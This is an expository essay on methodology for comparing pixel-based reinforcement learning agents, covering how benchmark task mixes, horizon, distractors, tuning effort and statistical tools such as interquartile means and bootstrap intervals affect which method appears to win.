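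In the lock task where the reward comes only at the end, predicting the immediate reward doesn't train the encoder to record an early mistake. Reconstruction doesn't depend on rewards, so one would expect it to improve relative to reward-based objectives as the delay grows, at least with a plain background.

Artificially shortening the horizon can remove such information altogether. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that long horizons were a major reason why agents stopped improving, even with up to 1,000 times more recorded data than usual. Methods that shorten the horizon helped substantially. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training only on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. If we cut the lock's episodes into segments of five pushes and give a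 reward only at the end of the episode, the first three segments contain no reward whatever the agent does.

### Does the horizon change which method wins?

These mechanisms make it plausible that the ranking of pixel-based methods depends on the horizon, as Tomar and colleagues claim, but there is little direct evidence. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the horizon. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced Dreamer, compared training objectives for its world model and varied the length of imagined rollouts, but in separate experiments.

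More recent studies come closer to isolating how task horizon affects comparisons of image encoders. *RoboHorizon* (2025) compares several ways of training the visual part of a world model on four short and nine long manipulation tasks. However, the short and long groups contain different tasks, and three of the long ones come from another benchmark, so the groups differ in more than horizon. *MAC-v2* (2026) tests agents that learn from recorded images on 25 long manipulation tasks and 10 more varied ones, so its groups also differ in more than horizon. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the learning algorithm and network design affect how well agents reach goals further away than those they trained on, but it doesn't compare image encoders.

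A long task can also widen the gap between two methods without changing their order. *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning* (2025) reviews results on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot carries out up to five instructions in a row. As methods improved, success on the first instruction rose from 89.7% to 98.2%, while success on all five rose from 31.5% to 78.1%. If every instruction were equally hard and independent of the others, the first-instruction rates alone would predict 58% and 91% success on all five. Much of the larger gap on five instructions therefore comes from repeating a small difference five times. The review suggests that better representations alone do little for long-horizon planning, but its comparison of published systems can't establish that.

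None of these studies keeps the images, physics and reward density fixed while varying only how far ahead an agent has to look. A researcher could approximate this by delaying every reward in a dense-reward task by $n$ steps and adding $n$ steps to the end of each episode to deliver the remaining rewards. This would scale every policy's discounted return by $\gamma^n$ and leave the best policy unchanged. Pending rewards would add noise to the critic's targets, so the test would need to control for it, for example with an agent that also receives a list of those rewards. If reconstruction overtook reward prediction as $n$ increased, that would be direct evidence that reward delay can change the ranking.

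## When a claim that one method beats another is justified

Tomar and colleagues want researchers to stop claiming that one method beats another on a whole benchmark, and to name the kind of task on which it does. They argue that every method makes assumptions about its environment. Reconstruction assumes that most of the variation in the image comes from things that matter, reward prediction assumes that informative rewards arrive, and cropping assumes that nothing important is near the edge. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the benchmark. The usual Control Suite tasks, for example, all have plain backgrounds, and most have dense rewards. If the ranking of methods reverses when such properties change, a benchmark average depends on how many tasks of each kind the designers happened to include.

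Anyone can infer these assumptions almost directly from the methods' loss functions and check what a benchmark contains. The argument therefore depends mostly on the reversals, for which the evidence is good with distractors but limited with reward density and horizon. A reversal requires the gap between two methods to change sign, not just size. If one method leads by 0.3 on plain backgrounds and by 0.05 on distracting ones, it leads on any mix of the two, so a claim that it is better doesn't need to specify the background.

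### How the mix of tasks decides the winner

Suppose method A scores 0.8 on clean tasks and 0.3 on distracted ones, while method B scores 0.6 and 0.5. If a share $p$ of the benchmark's tasks are clean, the averages are

$$\bar A=0.3+0.5p,\qquad \bar B=0.5+0.1p$$

When 70% of the tasks are clean, A leads B 0.65 to 0.57. At 50% they tie at 0.55, and at 30% B leads 0.53 to 0.45. The methods are the same in each case, so whoever chose the mix of tasks also determined the winner, probably without meaning to.

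In Luo and colleagues' results, RAP averaged 801 on clean backgrounds and 618 on colour videos, while MICo averaged 707 and 695. RAP would therefore have the higher average on a benchmark if more than about 45% of its tasks had clean backgrounds, and MICo would if fewer did. Two tasks caused more than half of RAP's drop on colour videos, though, so a different set of tasks could easily move that threshold.

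Atari has no distractors of this kind, but its rankings also depend on the choice of games. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) took published scores for all 57 classic games and computed the consensus ranking, the one that disagrees least with the rankings in the individual games. In each of 15 games, at least eight pairs of agents were in the opposite order from the consensus. A benchmark with too many of those games would misrepresent the whole set. Castro found that even the order of DQN and Rainbow can depend on which subset of games a researcher picks.

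The largest test of this kind concerns agents that learn from recorded data. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets. They then drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 datasets for continuous control. The winner on a subset differed from the winner on the full set in 24.7% of subsets with 10 datasets and 15.5% of those with 20. Studies commonly use 10 to 20 datasets. The best algorithms were often close, so some of these changes of winner reflect near-ties rather than differences between tasks. Even so, they make a ranking from ten tasks a weak basis for a general claim.

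### Budget and tuning

Before asking which kind of task favours a method, researchers have to make sure that nothing else favours it.

The history of Atari 100K shows the risk of comparing a new method with a baseline tuned for a different training budget. Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark together with SimPLe, an agent with a world model, and showed that SimPLe beat Rainbow after 100,000 steps. They ran Rainbow with its published settings, which had been chosen for runs 500 times as long. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) report in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* that another group then retuned Rainbow for the small budget, and the resulting agent, DER, outperformed SimPLe.

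The names of the training budgets are easy to misread, because "100K" refers to the agent's actions and "200M", the older standard, refers to frames. Castro lists other Atari studies that stopped at 4, 40 or 100 million frames, and says the ranking of algorithms can be highly sensitive to this choice. A method that learns quickly and then stalls will win in a short run but lose in a longer one. Learning curves are more useful than a single final score because they usually show whether the ranking is about to change.

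A change of budget may also call for new hyperparameters. Obando-Ceron and colleagues propose a score for how much a hyperparameter depends on the setting. They rank its possible values in each setting, for example at two different budgets, and see how far each value moves:

$$\mathrm{THC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\max(\mathrm{rank}_i)-\min(\mathrm{rank}_i)}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of values tested. If one of five learning rates ranks first at 100,000 steps and fourth at ten million, it contributes 3/4 to the sum. A score of 0 means the order never changes, so researchers can keep the old value. If the score is high, they should probably tune that hyperparameter again.

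One method can appear to beat another only because it was tuned more. Suppose a method's score under random hyperparameters is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ random settings then scores $n/(n+1)$ on average, which is 0.83 for five settings and 0.98 for fifty. If a researcher tries fifty settings for a new method and five for an identical baseline, the new method should score about 0.15 higher on average.

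Real tuning also changes rankings. In a comparison on 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues first ran several algorithms with settings based on the original papers, then with settings they tuned themselves. After tuning, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ. They tried up to 200 settings per algorithm and dataset, and most of the improvement in continuous control came within the first 25 to 50. The ranking took longer to settle than the scores, so a search can find good settings for every method and still leave their order uncertain.

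Extra random seeds don't make up for poor tuning. In 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset that Omi and colleagues examined, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds. The two were about equal only among the best quarter of settings. Many papers use their computing budget to run five or ten seeds of a single configuration, which measures the variation between seeds precisely but misses the usually larger variation between settings.

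A comparison is fairer when both methods are tuned with the same effort, meaning the same number of settings tried, the same range searched and the same rule for choosing among them. Giving both methods identical hyperparameters is less fair because the shared values may suit one of them better, as they may have in Li and colleagues' comparison of auxiliary losses. According to Castro, researchers should ideally tune on one set of games and compare on another, a practice that has become less common.

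### Camera, preprocessing and scoring

Camera framing may affect which of two forms of augmentation does better. In tests by Tomar and colleagues, cropping did better than flipping with the standard camera but not with the zoomed-out one. The lead was too small to establish that framing made the difference, but a paper recommending cropping should still report where the robot was in the image.

Resolution and action repeat have to match for the same reason, and so do choices that researchers often leave to a software library. In Atari games with several lives, a library can end the training episode when the agent loses a life or only when the game is over. Castro notes that the popular libraries CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it at each lost life by default, whereas Dopamine and Gymnasium don't. When he trained DQN both ways, this choice had a large effect on performance. So did the choice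 between allowing all 18 joystick actions and only those that do something in the game. Two results reported as "DQN on Breakout" can therefore come from slightly different problems.

Scoring rules differ too. Most researchers report an agent's performance at the end of training, but some report the best evaluation along the way, which favors lucky results. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that CURL's published Atari 100K scores used a rule of this second kind. When they applied the same rule to DER, it scored far above CURL, although the published numbers had suggested that CURL was better.

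Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper, as Tomar and colleagues did for DBC and TIA, introduces all of these differences.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Once the settings match, a lead on a fixed set of tasks could still be luck. Agarwal and colleagues trained five agents 100 times each on all 26 games of Atari 100K. They repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what researchers with three, five or ten runs would have reported. The median score across games, the usual summary at the time, was unreliable. For instance, DER probably outperforms OTR, although OTR had the higher published median. With medians, researchers would need about 25 runs to detect a true improvement of 25%, and about 100 to detect one of 10%.

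They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which averages the middle half of the scores from all runs and tasks. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 9, the ordinary mean is 1.5, which is higher than seven of the scores because the 9 raises it so much. The interquartile mean is $(0.4+0.5+0.5+0.6)/4=0.5$. It also varies less than the median from one sample of runs to the next, because it averages half of the scores, while the median depends on only the middle one or two.

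A stratified bootstrap then estimates the uncertainty:

1. For each task separately, draw as many runs as there were, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the new collection.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With five runs on each of 26 games, each bootstrap repetition draws 130 scores. Pooling the tasks makes the method usable with few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but warns that it generally needs more data than a classical interval based on Student's t-distribution, which is better when its assumptions hold.

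Researchers should compare two methods by calculating an interval for the difference between their scores, because the methods' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. Suppose one method's interval runs from 0.50 to 0.60 and another's from 0.58 to 0.68. If the runs are independent and the errors roughly normal, the difference is 0.08 with a margin of about 0.07, so its interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.15.

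These tools would have prevented some published claims. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined nine agents on six Control Suite tasks and found that most did not consistently rank above the agents they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, one method was published as an improvement over an earlier one but had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating it on a randomly chosen game.

### Why more runs can't fix a skewed benchmark

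The bootstrap resamples runs but not tasks, so its interval describes what would happen if someone repeated the experiment on the same tasks with new random seeds. With a thousand runs per task, the interval would be narrow enough to establish that method A leads on a benchmark with 70% clean tasks, and also that method B leads on one with 30% clean tasks.

The interquartile mean can even make the result depend more on the mix. Assume that every run of a method gets the same score on tasks of the same kind:

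| Clean tasks | Mean, A | Mean, B | Interquartile mean, A | Interquartile mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

At 70%, A's lead doubles from 0.08 to 0.16, because the discarded bottom quarter is all distracted tasks, where A is weak. If at least three quarters of the tasks were clean, the distracted ones wouldn't affect the interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues designed the measure to resist outliers, but it discards extreme scores whether they are freak results or come from a kind of task that the benchmark underrepresents.

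They also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each possible score. With 70% clean tasks, A's curve would drop from 100% to 70% at a score of 0.3, so the failures would at least be visible. A reader would still need the individual task scores to see that all the failures had a distracting background.

No confidence interval can correct for unequal tuning or a generous scoring rule. Both shift the scores themselves, so more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

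### Small groups of tasks, and groups chosen afterwards

Splitting a benchmark into categories leaves fewer tasks in each, which makes the average gap between two methods less certain. Suppose this gap varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average gap is then about 0.06 over 26 games and 0.11 over seven, the size of Tomar and colleagues' dense-reward group. Their sparse category for the Control Suite contains a single task, so the variation between tasks can't be estimated. Running each game more often doesn't solve the problem, because extra runs reduce the noise between seeds but not the differences between games.

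One answer is to use the same tasks in both categories. If method A does unusually well with the cheetah's body, it should do so both in front of a plain wall and in front of a film. Much of that advantage then cancels when researchers compare the gap between the methods in one category with the gap in the other. This works only for properties that researchers can switch on and off.

Researchers can check whether a category of datasets affects the ranking of methods more than a random group of the same size would. Omi and colleagues grouped their continuous-control datasets by what had produced the recordings, such as people, trained agents or scripted controllers. They compared the rankings of methods between groups using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average $\tau$ was about 0.17 between sources and about 0.26 between random groups of the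 same sizes. Most of the disagreement between sources would therefore have appeared with any groups this small, and only the remaining difference suggests that the source matters.

A more serious danger is that researchers choose the categories after seeing the scores. When Omi and colleagues searched 8,000 random subsets of their datasets, they found, for each of three algorithms, a subset of 10 to 12 datasets on which it came first by a margin. Researchers who define the category afterwards could claim that almost any method is the best "on tasks of a certain kind".

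Testing many categories causes trouble even without bad intentions. If two methods are equally good and a researcher tests eight independent categories at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is

$$1-0.95^8\approx34\%$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, recommends correcting for multiple tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a 5% threshold becomes 0.625% for eight categories. This makes a real difference even harder to detect in small categories, so answering one objection worsens the other. A practical solution is to test only a few categories, each chosen for a reason, and to name them before training begins. Tomar and colleagues took most of their Atari categories from an earlier paper, which offers some protection.

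The best way to check a category is to see if it predicts the best algorithm on tasks that weren't used to define it. Omi and colleagues did this by training a model to recommend three algorithms for a dataset based on properties such as the source of the recordings, the length of the episodes and the type of reward. For each test, they left a whole family of environments out of the training data. The model's three recommendations included the best algorithm for 63% of the datasets, while the three algorithms with the highest overall averages included it for 47%. On a scale where 1 is the performance of the policy that made the recordings, the best of the model's three fell short of the best algorithm by 0.030, and the best of the overall three by 0.091. The 95% interval for this improvement is 0.011 to 0.130.

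This is good evidence that a conditional claim can be useful on new tasks, but it comes from agents that learn from recorded data. Nobody has run a similar test on methods for training image encoders. The most informative properties were the source of the recordings and the average episode length, and the first has no counterpart for an agent that gathers its own data.

### Properties that change together

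Comparing two suites changes many properties at once, which seriously weakens Tomar and colleagues' eight categories. The objection applies even when two suites look closely matched. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on Control Suite tasks, first from state vectors and then from images. It ranked the agents in every run by how quickly they learned and averaged the ranks. Two of the agents, DTD3 and DSAC, predict a distribution of returns. DTD3 had the better average rank from state vectors (2.4 against 2.8), but DSAC had the better one from images (2.5 against 2.9). This reversal doesn't by itself show that DSAC copes better with pixels, because the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways too.

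But the state version had seven tasks with ten runs each, and the image version had five tasks with five runs each. The image version also included an extra agent, DrQ-v2, which can alter the order of two other agents without changing their scores. Suppose X beats Y in one run and Y beats X in the next, so that their average ranks are equal. If a third agent lands between them in the first run and last in the second, X's ranks are 1 and 2 and Y's are 3 and 1. X now leads with an average rank of 1.5 to Y's 2. This effect alone could account for the swap between DTD3 and DSAC, given the gap of 0.4 ranks.

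The background tests of Luo and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they changed only the background. Differences in bodies, rewards or physics therefore can't explain why RAP leads with a clean background and MICo leads with colour videos. Their other main result, that SimSR is best with noisy state vectors and RAP is best with images, is harder to interpret because the tasks and the kinds of noise also differ.

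### Agents that do well everywhere

Conditional claims would matter less if one agent were good at everything. DreamerV3 comes closest among the pixel-based agents. Its designers ran it with one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks, including Atari, Procgen and the Control Suite, and it outperformed many specialised methods. Fujimoto and colleagues also sought a general agent, but without a world model. Akgül and colleagues' agent, DAIF, had the best average rank in each of their three suites, so it would stay ahead on that measure however those suites were weighted.

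These results rule out a strong version of the argument, in which any method can succeed on one kind of task only by failing on another. Careful tuning on each task also can't explain why a fixed configuration works on a hundred tasks.

Testing a method on many suites doesn't necessarily test it on many properties, though. The standard versions of Atari, Procgen and the Control Suite have no video playing in the background, so success on all three shows little about how a method handles distractors. In Hutson and colleagues' tests, DreamerV3's score on cheetah run fell by more than half when a greyscale video was added, and in Morihira and colleagues' tests it did poorly when the important object was tiny. DreamerV3 works across many suites, but it can still do poorly when an image violates the assumption behind its reconstruction loss.

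An agent can also be a sensible default without being the best choice for a known task. In Omi and colleagues' results, trying the three algorithms with the best overall averages lost 0.091 on average, which many users would accept if they knew little about their task. Someone who already knows that the robot will work in front of a busy street can take that into account when choosing an algorithm.

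### Changing one property on the same tasks

The objections about confounding and small samples lead to the same experiment. Researchers should take one set of tasks, train both methods on every task with and without the property in question, and keep everything else the same. The quantity of interest is how much the gap between the methods changes:

$$\Delta=(A_{\text{distracted}}-B_{\text{distracted}})-(A_{\text{clean}}-B_{\text{clean}})$$

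In the example above, $\Delta = (0.3-0.5)-(0.8-0.6)=-0.4$. If the interval for $\Delta$ excludes zero, the property affects the comparison. To claim that the ranking reverses, researchers also need to show that A is better on the clean tasks and that B is better on the distracted ones, each with its own interval. Many results that look like reversals would probably pass the test for $\Delta$ but fail one of the other two.

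Some properties are easy to isolate. Software can play a video behind a simulated robot without changing the physics, and Pharos can switch a game's observations between vectors and images. Reward density and delay take more care, but researchers could make rewards sparser or delay them without changing the best policy. A test with a zoomed-out camera also makes the robot look smaller, so it needs a control in which the robot shrinks in front of a plain wall.

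Testing every combination of two properties would answer questions that changing one at a time can't, such as whether reconstruction still helps with rare rewards when a film plays in the background. Six tasks, two backgrounds, two reward densities and two methods make 48 combinations, or 480 runs at ten runs each. Trying 25 hyperparameter settings once in each combination would add 1,200 runs, bringing the total to 1,680, not much more than the roughly 1,500 in the study by Tomar and colleagues.

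Whether to retune for each condition depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer. Retuning shows how well each method can do with distractors. Keeping the settings from the clean tasks, as Stone and colleagues did with SAC, shows how well a method performs after a change its user didn't expect.

### What to report

A paper that compares two pixel-based methods should give its readers:

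- the properties of the tasks, with measured values where possible, such as the share of informative rewards under a random policy and under a trained one
- the type of distractor, including whether it moves, whether it responds to the agent, and whether the test backgrounds are new
- the interaction budget in both environment steps and agent decisions, with learning curves
- the encoder, image size, frame stacking, action repeat, camera position and augmentation
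- the discount factor used in training and the one used in scoring, which is usually 1
- the library versions and any options that change the environment, such as ending an episode when the agent loses a life
- the hyperparameter ranges, the number of settings tried for each method, and the tasks used for tuning
- the scoring rule, the number of runs, and the score of every run on every task
- an interval for the difference between the methods in each condition
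- which categories the researchers chose before they saw the results.

Scores for individual runs are worth reporting because they let other people recalculate the result for a different mix of tasks. Most of this list fits in an appendix, but the claim itself should include the conditions. For example, a justified claim might be that on six Control Suite tasks with dense rewards, after 500,000 steps and equal tuning, method A scored 0.2 higher than method B with plain backgrounds and 0.2 lower when the backgrounds were unfamiliar driving videos.
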